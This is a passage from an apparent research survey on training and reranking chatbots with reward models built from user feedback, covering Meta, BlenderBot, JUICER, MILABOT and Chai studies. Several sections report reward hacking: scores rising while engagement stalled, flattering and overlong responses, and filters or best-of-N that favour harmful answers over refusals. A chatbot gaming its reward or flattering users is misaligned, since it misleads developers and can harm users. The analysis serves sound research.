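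A score that correlates highly with test results can also lead to bad decisions, as Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. Most changes that a developer tests make almost no difference, but some make a large one. A score could follow the large changes closely and still give a confident but wrong prediction about whether a particular new version is better.

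Their own system, also at Meta, starts with a model that predicts whether a user will begin a new session within six hours of the current one ending. This is an implicit signal about a session, but the model scores one response at a time, given the conversation before it. Each candidate chatbot responds to 4,832 fixed prompts. Each prompt is a conversation cut off at a turn where a language model judged that the next response could make the most difference to the user. The researchers average the candidate's scores and compare them with the current chatbot's. They then use a formula to convert the difference into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

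The developers counted a prediction as a predicted change only if its margin of error excluded zero, and as correct only if the live result also clearly differed from zero in the same direction. They then calculated F1, using clear live changes as the positive cases.

On 286 comparisons that included data used in development, the raw scores reached an F1 of 75.8%, compared with 82.9% for the full system. The researchers then froze the system and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. The full system reached an F1 of 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction, while the raw scores fell to 34.3% and did so 31 times.

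The raw scores looked almost good enough on familiar experiments, but they would have badly misled a developer who relied on them for the next ones. Li and colleagues make the same point about held-out prediction. It uses responses from chatbots already in service, so it can't show how a reward model will score the behaviour of a new chatbot.

The researchers' evidence for the full system has limits. Many comparisons shared a chatbot, so they weren't independent, and the researchers settled on their analysis after seeing the results. Predictions were also most accurate when the two chatbots belonged to different capability tiers, but most decisions before a release are between versions much closer in capability.

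### Why a good prediction can fail under training

None of the ten chatbots in the P[Love] test had learned from P[Love]. They differed for other reasons, such as new training data, and the versions that users liked more also scored higher. Training a chatbot on the score changes this relationship, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the score's flaws. For example, if P[Love] overrates some phrase, training can teach the chatbot to use it more often. Training can also push the score beyond the range that the ten chatbots covered, where the test provides no evidence that the correlation holds.

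When Nie and colleagues tested version 12 of their social chatbot, its reward-model scores jumped while user engagement stalled. Even using the score to approve releases can contribute to this kind of mismatch, because a developer who tests fifty candidates and releases the highest-scoring one will tend to pick one that the reward model overrates.

A reward model's benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same method. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on independent tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions. The other's performance collapsed.

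*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in how good the policies became, while their accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. A benchmark may predict training results well only when it resembles what the developer wants the policy to do, though researchers have an interest in showing that their own benchmark works.

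*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy was a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depended on the training set-up. The paper advises developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of just using the top-ranked model.

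### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

All these tests need a reliable judgment of which response is better, and researchers increasingly use another model to make it. Two groups disagree about whether user feedback has failed such tests because the feedback is noisy or because the judges are poor.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* studied complaints in users' follow-up messages, which are implicit signals about single responses. The researchers took 1,000 examples each from WildChat and LMSYS in which a user had complained. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote two new responses to each original request, one given only the request and the other also given the old response and the complaint. An existing reward model compared the two new responses.

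| Data | Response written with the complaint wins, when the reward model reads the complaint | Response written with the complaint wins, when it reads only the original request |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat | 44% | 9% |

Including the complaint in the reward model's input didn't help. The very low figures in the last column are less surprising. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, a judge who sees only the first message has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe.

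The researchers also trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten responses per run. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, models trained on responses written with the complaint scored higher than those trained on responses written without it in three of four comparisons, and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, they scored lower in all four. Mistral trained on the WildChat data scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following requests that are already clear.

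They also tried ignoring what users had written and training the models towards responses that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data, but Mistral improved on most measures.

Some of the noise came from errors in identifying feedback, not from the users. When two of the researchers sorted the same messages by hand into praise, complaint or neither, they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, which did the sorting at scale, was much less reliable. In conversations the researchers had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the real cases.

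Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful but the judges fail to notice this. To build examples with known errors, they first took strong responses to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. This produced 2,000 faulty responses, each paired with a short simulated complaint explaining the fix. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

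Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each response with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picked the better one. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that only the revision made with the complaint had dealt with it.

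| Data and model revising | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge prefers the only fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B on inserted errors, the paper's main text gives 43% and 78% instead of the 49% and 81% in its detailed results.)

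Complaints helped both models fix more errors, but the judge often chose a revision that still contained the error. The grinder chat shows how this can happen. A response that says 30 days is better than one that says 14, but a judge can't determine that without the shop's policy, and may choose whichever reads better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without the complaint changed style more and substance less.

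They also tested whether models judge badly where they lack knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions where only one fixed the error. It chose the corrected revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it. This difference fits their explanation, though some errors may be harder both to fix and to spot.

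The evidence from inserted errors is fairly solid, because people who checked a sample agreed well with the automatic check on whether a revision had fixed the problem (kappa 0.81). For real complaints the kappa was only 0.24, apparently also between a human and the automatic check. The claim that the judge recognised a real fix in only 34% or 54% of cases relies on this check to identify the real fixes, and a human reader often disagreed with it. The check also measures whether a revision did what the user asked, which isn't always an improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the check an approximation for real complaints.

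Before their experiment on real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to remove feedback that reflected one person's wishes and wouldn't apply to others with the same question. Only 48% of the complaints remained after this filtering. Unfiltered feedback may therefore be a poor guide for training a general chatbot, even though many complaints contain information that a language model doesn't have.

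The training results are still in dispute. GPT-4 scored the WildBench responses and may have undervalued real corrections, which would explain the losses there, or the models may have learned bad habits from the complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to hold for training, but they tested only revisions of single responses.

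## How are the scores used to filter training data?

Developers use reward-model scores to filter logged conversations, new responses generated for rejection sampling, and prompts. They filter prompts before the chatbot responds to them, by choosing which user messages to use in training.

The filters below all score single responses. A filter that used conversation-level ratings directly would keep or discard whole conversations. In the grinder chat, the thumbs-down would remove all six responses, including the fifth, which solved the problem.

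### JUICER: correcting bad responses

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) presents JUICER, a system built at Meta for chatbots whose users rarely press thumbs-up or thumbs-down but often explain in their next message what went wrong. The data came from *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), in which paid crowdworkers talked with chatbots and judged every response. Shi and colleagues hid 80% of these judgments to imitate scarce feedback.

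JUICER uses the remaining labels to train two models. A satisfaction classifier predicts whether a response is good, and a reply corrector rewrites a bad response using the user's explanation. The classifier then labels the other 80% of responses. For each bad response, the corrector writes 60 new versions, and the classifier selects the best one or drops the example if it labels all 60 bad. The chatbot then trains on the good responses and the corrections. The researchers left out complaints that didn't point to a better response, which removed about 38% of the corrections.

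Crowdworkers judged 33.2% of the original chatbot's responses good, compared with 41.9% after training with JUICER. Training only on the corrections people had written for the labelled fifth of the data gave 39.4%, so most of this gain did not require the filter. Adding DIRECTOR, a method that also learns from bad responses, to JUICER raised the figure to 45.5%.

The rewriting seems to have mattered more than the filtering. On new topics, the chatbot's word overlap with human-written responses was 17.9 both after training on people's corrections and in a version that used the responses the classifier judged good. It rose to 18.5 with the rewritten responses.

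The classifier also depended on unusually helpful users. It was about 95% accurate when given the crowdworker's next message and about 75% accurate without it. On logs from a public chatbot, whose users didn't have to explain their complaints, it was only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

### BlenderBot 3x: filtering the logs of a public chatbot

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) analysed 227,000 conversations between users and BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta had put on a public website. Users had marked some responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the thumbs-up responses as good, compared with 82.5% of responses with no reaction. They also rated as good 53% of the responses that users had flagged as nonsensical, so a filter that removed every response with a thumbs-down would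 have discarded many acceptable ones.

The team trained a reward model on about 94,000 user reactions, 23,000 crowdworker labels and several safety data sets, and used it to label every response in the logs. They then compared ways of training a small version of the chatbot.

| Logged responses used in training | Share of new responses the reward model rates good | Word overlap with expert-written responses |
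|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All of them | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Those with user reactions, as good and bad examples | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Those the reward model rates good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| All, with the reward model sorting them into good and bad examples | 90.4% | 17.5 |

Filtering appears to help a lot in the middle column, but those scores come from the same reward model that chose the training data. The chatbot trained on the filtered set had no more word overlap with expert responses than the one trained on the unfiltered logs. The improvement in overlap came from also training the chatbot to avoid the rejected responses, using a loss that makes their words less likely. Word overlap is a crude measure, so filtering alone may have had benefits that this measure missed.

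The researchers then trained the full-size chatbot in three rounds, using both good and bad examples. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's responses as good, compared with 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Users of the public site gave the final version, BlenderBot 3x, more thumbs-up (3.47% of responses, up from 2.12%) and slightly fewer thumbs-down. The researchers did not measure the filter's effect separately from the rest of the training at this size.

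### Later systems that learn from complaints

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, applied a similar idea to WildChat. When a user asked for changes, a language model rewrote the earlier response to address the request. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original and filtered the rest for general quality. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other, without using a separate reward model during training.

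OpenAI's o3 compared the results with ChatGPT's original responses. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the win rate by 2.5 percentage points, while training on filtered ones raised it by 23.4. This is strong evidence that complaints need filtering, but the filter was an existing reward model that also read a summary of the user's past preferences, so the experiment doesn't test a filter trained on user ratings. Imitating only the preferred responses worked less well than training on the pairs, which agrees with the BlenderBot result.

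*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turns complaints into explicit rules before rewriting the response. If a user objects that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might require plainer language and more about the social impact. The method discards every conversation without feedback, so its training set overrepresents the users who complain and the tasks they complain about. *Reading Between the Lines* proposes selecting coding conversations with strongly positive or negative predicted sentiment, since developers can learn from failures as well as successes.

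### When a filter's mistakes fall on refusals

Suppose a developer has 1,000 logged conversations, of which 300 are good. A filter that keeps 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones leaves 240 good and 140 bad, which raises the share of good conversations from 30% to 63%.

That figure doesn't show which conversations the filter gets wrong. Suppose that 120 of the conversations contain a harmful request, and that the chatbot correctly refused half of these requests and answered the other half. A filter trained on the ratings of users who dislike refusals might produce this result:

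| Conversations | In the logs | In the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 60 | 12 |
| Other good conversations | 240 | 228 |
| Harmful answers | 60 | 48 |
| Other bad conversations | 640 | 92 |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 |

The filter still keeps 80% of the good conversations and 20% of the bad ones, so the filtered set is still 63% good. But the chatbot refused 50% of the harmful requests in the logs and only 20% of those in the filtered set. Fine-tuning on this set would teach the chatbot to comply with 80% of harmful requests. To notice the problem, a developer needs to measure the filter's errors on refusals separately.

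A milder version of this may have happened with BlenderBot. In the most hostile conversations, the share of the small chatbot's responses that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after it trained on the reward model's labels, even though the reward model had learned from safety data. Xu, Ju and colleagues suggest that some responses labelled good were unsafe.

They fixed this by writing examples that the logs lacked. They replaced unsafe responses with polite refusals that named the topic, and trained the chatbot not to use these refusals in harmless conversations. The share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, with no drop in the reward model's overall score. A developer can also correct the reward model's training labels, as *WildReward* did for complaints about justified refusals.

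### Rejection sampling in Meta's social chatbots

Logs contain only what earlier chatbots wrote. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues therefore generated new responses to logged prompts. They first removed private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. They also made sure that at least 10% of the prompts came from the first turn of a conversation, and that no single character accounted for more than 3%. For each prompt, the algorithm then works as follows:

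1. Choose the candidate model that best suits the prompt.
2. Generate *k* responses with that model.
3. Score all *k* responses and find the highest-scoring one.
4. Add that response to the training set if its score reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise skip the prompt.

Suppose *k* is 4 and the responses score 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3. With a threshold of 0.9, the second response enters the training set. With a threshold of 1.5, none does. The threshold is needed because even the best of the four responses could be poor.

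A fixed threshold could also exclude prompts from long conversations even when the best response was good, a problem that Nie and colleagues don't discuss. Their preference model gave systematically lower scores in long conversations, so the threshold would exclude more of those prompts. A separate threshold for each conversation length would reduce this effect.

Some of the candidate models had 405 billion parameters, while the chatbots that users talked to had 70 billion, so part of any improvement may have come from imitating a larger model. Nie and colleagues don't report how much rejection sampling contributed on its own.

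They rebuilt the training set for every new version, using the latest traffic. An A/B test supports using fresh prompts, though it tested them in reinforcement learning. It compared two chatbots trained from the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. Active users engaged 10.6% more with the chatbot trained on fresher prompts, and people used it slightly more regularly.

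### Why Meta used thumbs-up only for ranking

Nie and colleagues used two models, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and one predicting a thumbs-up, as additional scores when ranking the *k* responses. They did not use either model in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases in such models and had already seen, in version 12, the problems that over-optimising a reward model can cause.

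Ranking removes much of the harm from two of those biases. A predictor that gives high scores to every romantic conversation, or to every user who already sounds happy, raises the scores of all *k* responses to a prompt by a similar amount, so their order hardly changes. Reinforcement learning algorithms that compare responses to the same prompt, such as GRPO, benefit in much the same way.

The preferences for long answers and flattering goodbyes don't cancel out, because they affect some of the *k* responses more than others, but they can only influence which of those *k* responses ranks highest. This is a reasonable argument for Meta's choice, but Nie and colleagues report no experiment without the two extra scores, so it is unclear whether those scores improved the training set.

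### Choosing prompts by variance

Training time is limited, so developers prefer prompts that the chatbot handles badly. When Nie and colleagues picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented fourfold because the preference model scored long conversations lower.

For reinforcement learning, they had more confidence in the variance of the scores, which measures how much responses to the same prompt differ. Suppose the chatbot writes four responses to each of two prompts:

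| Prompt | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long role-play | −2.1, −2.0, −1.9, −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.005 |
| Request for advice | 1.5, −0.5, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

Choosing by average score would select the role-play, although its four responses are about equally good. Choosing by variance would select the request for advice, which the chatbot sometimes handles well and sometimes badly. A general bias against long conversations doesn't affect this choice, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the variance unchanged. High-variance prompts also suit GRPO, which gets no training signal from a prompt if all its scores are equal.

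Selecting prompts by variance misses those where every response is equally bad. Variance can also be high for trivial reasons, such as when a reward model gives higher scores to responses with emojis and only some responses contain them. Nie and colleagues report no direct test of the two methods, and elsewhere in the paper they still list low scores as a reason to select a prompt.

Chatbots can also pick up unwanted styles from prompts, regardless of how the reward model scores responses. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so emojis couldn't affect the scores. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The researchers now clean the prompts as well as the responses.

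### Is filtering safer than direct optimisation?

The main argument for filtering is that it limits how far a flawed score can shift the model in one round of training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that picking one of K samples makes any output at most K times as likely as before. If K is 10, a response that the chatbot writes once in 10,000 attempts can make up at most one in 1,000 of the selected responses. Also discarding selected responses that score below a threshold raises this limit. If half are discarded, the limit doubles.

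Filtering logs has a similar limit. In the example, the filter kept 380 of 1,000 conversations, so no kind of conversation could become more than about 2.6 times as common (1,000 / 380). Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. The KL penalty grows as the model changes more, but a high enough reward can outweigh it.

The limit applies to each round, however, and the effects multiply. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses flatter the user, and the reward model always scores these highest. If the developer picks the best of 10, the chance that at least one of the 10 is flattering is

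1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

If the next chatbot reproduces its training set exactly and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 63% after the second round and above 99.9% after the third, although no round exceeds the tenfold limit.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a more general result for a selector that chooses at random but favours higher rewards. When K is very large, *t* rounds of selection and retraining produce the same model as RLHF with β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1, and further rounds correspond to a weaker KL penalty. Eventually the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Mixing in original data at every round limits how far the model can move from where it started.

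These results assume that the reward stays the same and that each model learns its training data perfectly. The experiments used images and simple artificial data, so they don't show how quickly a chatbot would change. Meta's recipe should slow the process, because its fine-tuning starts from Llama 3.1 and mixes the selected responses with other data.

Whether repeated filtering does harm also depends on how well the score matches what users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that users' expected reward keeps rising if the two are positively correlated. If the correlation becomes negative, the expected reward may oscillate and move away from its maximum. The correlation that matters is among the current model's outputs, so a score that worked well in the first round can become misleading later.

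Developers can also improve the reward model between rounds. After the first round of training BlenderBot 3x, Xu, Ju and colleagues noticed that their reward model failed to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They added rules to catch these faults and accepted labels only when the model's confidence exceeded 80%. Quality continued to rise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated reinforcement learning in simulation, with reward models retrained on new feedback each round. Over-optimisation tended to decrease over the rounds, though policies initialised in some ways often failed to recover from early damage. Repeated training is therefore less dangerous when new feedback reveals the reward model's mistakes than when the same score is used to select the data every time.

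None of these studies directly tests whether filtering is safer than reinforcement learning. Jin et al. and the BlenderBot team compared imitating good responses with also learning from bad ones, and found that learning from both worked better, but they didn't measure which was more prone to reward hacking. A direct test would use the same user-signal model to filter data for one chatbot and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning for another, then compare the two in an A/B test. Both chatbots would have to be the same distance from the starting model, since a method that changes the chatbot less will usually look safer.

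## How are the scores used to choose which response a user sees?

Developers can also use the scores while the chatbot is running. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot generates N candidate responses, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so developers can restore its original behavior by turning the reward model off.

In the grinder chat, best-of-4 might produce three candidates with the wrong answer, 14 days, and one with the right answer, 30 days. The customer sees the right answer if the reward model scores that candidate highest. If all four candidates give 14 days, the customer sees a wrong answer no matter how good the reward model is.

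### How far best-of-N moves a chatbot

As in rejection sampling, picking one of N candidates makes any response at most N times as likely as before, but the average shift is smaller. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the chatbot with best-of-N and the chatbot without it is

log N − (N − 1) / N

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The formula can be derived from *u*, the fraction of the chatbot's possible responses that score lower than a given response. Without best-of-N, a response is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response with a given *u* by N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that users see. The N contributes log N to that average, and u^(N−1) subtracts (N − 1) / N.

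The formula gives about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. This means the responses users see are typically about 1.9 times as likely as they would be without selection when there are four candidates, and 6.3 times as likely when there are sixteen.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most make the better one certain, a shift of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is close to exact when every possible response is unlikely, as in long free text, but can be far too high for one-word answers.

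The bound on the divergence is larger when the divergence is measured in the opposite direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of N − 1 − log N, which is 1.6 nats for N = 4 and 12.2 for N = 16. Divergence in this direction is large when selection makes some of the model's usual responses very rare. With sixteen candidates, a response from the lower-scoring half reaches the user only once in 65,536 times.

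These limits apply to a single response. If the system uses best-of-4 for each of the six responses in the grinder chat, the limit for the whole conversation is 3.8 nats, and a particular conversation can become up to 4,096 times as likely.

### How much a weak score can help

The improvement in quality depends on how well the scores track quality among responses to the same message. Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected gain, in standard deviations of quality, is then

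ρ × (expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution)

The highest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of about 0.31 standard deviations. The table shows the gain for other values of N at the same correlation.

| N | Limit on divergence (nats) | Chosen response scores higher than an ordinary one | Expected gain in quality (standard deviations) | Chosen response is better than an ordinary one |
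|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.17 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.31 | 59% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 0.43 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.53 | 65% |

The third column is N / (N + 1), which Beirami and colleagues proved is the highest possible win rate. One more response after the first N would have a 1 in N + 1 chance of outscoring them all. A developer who judged best-of-4 by the reward model's own scores would see it win 80% of comparisons, but it actually gives a better response in 59%. Going from four candidates to sixteen requires generating four times as many responses and improves the chosen response by only 0.22 standard deviations. If the candidates are similar, a standard deviation is itself a small difference.

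The calculation also assumes that the score's errors are random, but some are systematic. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and the reward model has learned from users' complaints to score harmful answers above refusals. The user then sees a refusal only if every candidate is a refusal, which happens 66% of the time with four candidates and 19% of the time with sixteen. A developer can prevent harmful answers from being chosen by using a separate safety classifier to discard unsafe candidates before the ranking.

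A reward model that is accurate on average can still rank a bad response first, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows with a worst-case construction. Suppose the chatbot writes a certain bad response once in 16 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to rank it first. This mistake adds only 0.01 to the reward model's mean squared error (0.4² / 16). But with N = 16 candidates, the bad response is among them 64% of the time, and it wins whenever it appears. For a given mean squared error, the largest such overrating grows with the square root of N. A smaller N limits this problem, but the paper also proves that no selection method can do well with too few candidates if good responses are rare.

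Some experiments support this concern. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), a very small language model wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for human judges. Best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew. Yu et al. (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that lowering the scores of responses detected as unfamiliar substantially reduced reward hacking in best-of-N.

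### Ranking with Alexa users' ratings

Chatbots in the 2017 Alexa Prize usually had several components that each suggested a response. Some teams wrote rules to choose among the suggestions, while others trained a ranker. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's overview of the contest, describes one chatbot, Alana, that combined a ranker trained on users' ratings with another based on hand-designed features.

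*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed test of ranking with conversation-level ratings. Its chatbot, MILABOT, combined 22 components, including templates, search tools and neural networks. The reward model took in the conversation so far and a candidate response, and predicted the score from 1 to 5 that the user would give at the end. Serban and colleagues trained and tested the model on 4,340 rated conversations, labelling each response with its conversation's score.

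The predictions were poor. Their rank correlation with users' scores was 0.19, and their mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average. Serban and colleagues blame the small amount of data and the many things that affect a score, such as speech recognition errors and the user's mood.

Users were randomly assigned to one of six methods for choosing a response, and about 200 users rated each method. All the learned methods started from a model trained on crowdworkers' labels.

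| How MILABOT chose a response | Average user score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 |
| Model of crowdworkers' labels for single responses | 2.80 |
| Same model, retrained to match the reward model | 2.74 |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward model | 2.84 |
| Reinforcement learning directly on users' scores | 2.86 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulated conversations, with crowdworkers' labels as the reward | 3.15 |

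Neither method that used the reward model beat the hand-written rule. The margins of error were about 0.2 points, so the reward model may have helped or hurt slightly. The method trained in simulation did significantly better than the others, but in two later tests it scored 2.92 and 3.06, compared with 3.06 and 3.03 for the method trained directly on users' scores. Serban and colleagues didn't test the reward-model versions again.

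The reward model's design may explain part of the result. It was a linear regression on 23 features, 14 of which described the user's last message or the length of the conversation. Those 14 were the same for every candidate, so they could help predict the score but couldn't affect which response was chosen. The other nine were the response's length (counted in two ways), whether it contained only very common words, and six outputs based on the crowdworker model. Training on users' ratings could therefore do little more than adjust how much length and crowdworkers' judgements counted in the ranking.

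Other researchers looked for a better training target than the rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found that users' ratings in the same contest didn't correlate with the explicit feedback they gave during the conversation. It tested a ranker trained on conversation length instead, which is available even when the user gives no rating.

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, used users' replies, rather than explicit ratings, to rank individual responses. Their Alexa Prize chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, included a language model that wrote 20 candidates per turn. A simple rule normally chose the longest suitable one that contained a question. They collected about 394,000 of the language model's responses, each with the user's next message, and automatically labelled messages such as "what do you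 mean" or "that's not what I said" as signs of dissatisfaction. They then trained a model to predict dissatisfaction before it occurred and ranked candidates by its predictions. Human judges found that this ranking chose better responses, but the judges were members of the team because Amazon's privacy rules prevented outsiders from seeing the conversations.

Dissatisfaction is also an incomplete signal of errors. In a random sample of 100 responses, 53 contained an error, but users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those. Some users instead patiently explained to the chatbot how the world works. A ranker trained on complaints may therefore learn little about the errors that people tolerate.

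### Reranking compared with training on the same labels

*Learning New Skills after Deployment*, by Xu and colleagues, supplied the data for JUICER and compared reranking with two other uses of the same reactions to single responses. Paid crowdworkers judged single responses from two chatbots that could search the internet, then gave each whole conversation a final rating out of five. The researchers trained a reward model with 311 million parameters on the labels for single responses.

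One method uses the reward model to rerank candidate responses in service. Another uses it to pick the best candidates for fine-tuning, which is called rejection sampling. The third method, DIRECTOR, adds a second output to the chatbot that estimates, at each word, whether the response is turning into a bad one. The chatbot combines this estimate with its usual word probabilities.

| Use of the labels | BlenderBot 2: good responses | BlenderBot 2: final rating | SeeKeR: good responses | SeeKeR: final rating |
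|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Fine-tuning on the best candidates | 36.4% | 2.83 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |

Reranking modestly increased the share of good responses, and DIRECTOR increased it slightly more. For BlenderBot 2, only DIRECTOR's gain was statistically significant. But none of the methods clearly raised people's final rating of the whole conversation.

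Xu and colleagues suggest that DIRECTOR outperformed reranking because reranking works only if one of the candidates is good. This probably isn't the whole explanation. If a third of candidates were good and their quality varied independently, at least one of four would be good 80% of the time, and a perfect reward model would choose it. Reranking actually chose a good response 36% of the time. Either the candidates tended to be bad at the same time, for example because they relied on the same bad search result, or the reward model often missed the good one.

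More informative feedback also helped more. When BlenderBot 2 was trained on better responses written by crowdworkers, 40.3% of its responses were good. When DIRECTOR was combined with corrections to the chatbot's search queries and its use of the search results, the figure was 47.0%.

### Chai's experiments on engagement

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) found larger effects on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, they used best-of-4 with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters they had fine-tuned on novels. Their reward models were much smaller, mostly versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

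Most of the researchers' labels were implicit signals about single responses. Under one label, a response counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards. Under another, it counted as bad if the user pressed the button to generate a new one. The researchers gave groups of at least 10,000 new users either the plain chatbot or one with a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot.

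| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of responses retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise this to about 13%. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the combined label may not be better than the retry label alone. Both seem to have retained more users than the continuation label, which produced the longest conversations, so a developer who chose among the three models by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention.

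Adding training data lengthened conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Each tenfold increase in training examples, up to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The reward model also worked with a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Switching to that version lengthened conversations by about 17%, adding the reward model lengthened them by about 37%, and the two effects were roughly additive.

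Chai also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations much less than those trained on the continuation label. Models that predicted whether a response would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and those that predicted at least three stars by 9.8%. Models that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding excellent ones. But judging the models by conversation length favours the continuation label, and they didn't run the 30-day retention test for star ratings.

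The random assignment makes this good evidence that reranking can change how much people use a chatbot, although the paper is unfinished and has "X%" in place of some results. It is much weaker evidence that users got better responses, because the researchers never checked the responses the reward model selected.

### Signals that made responses worse

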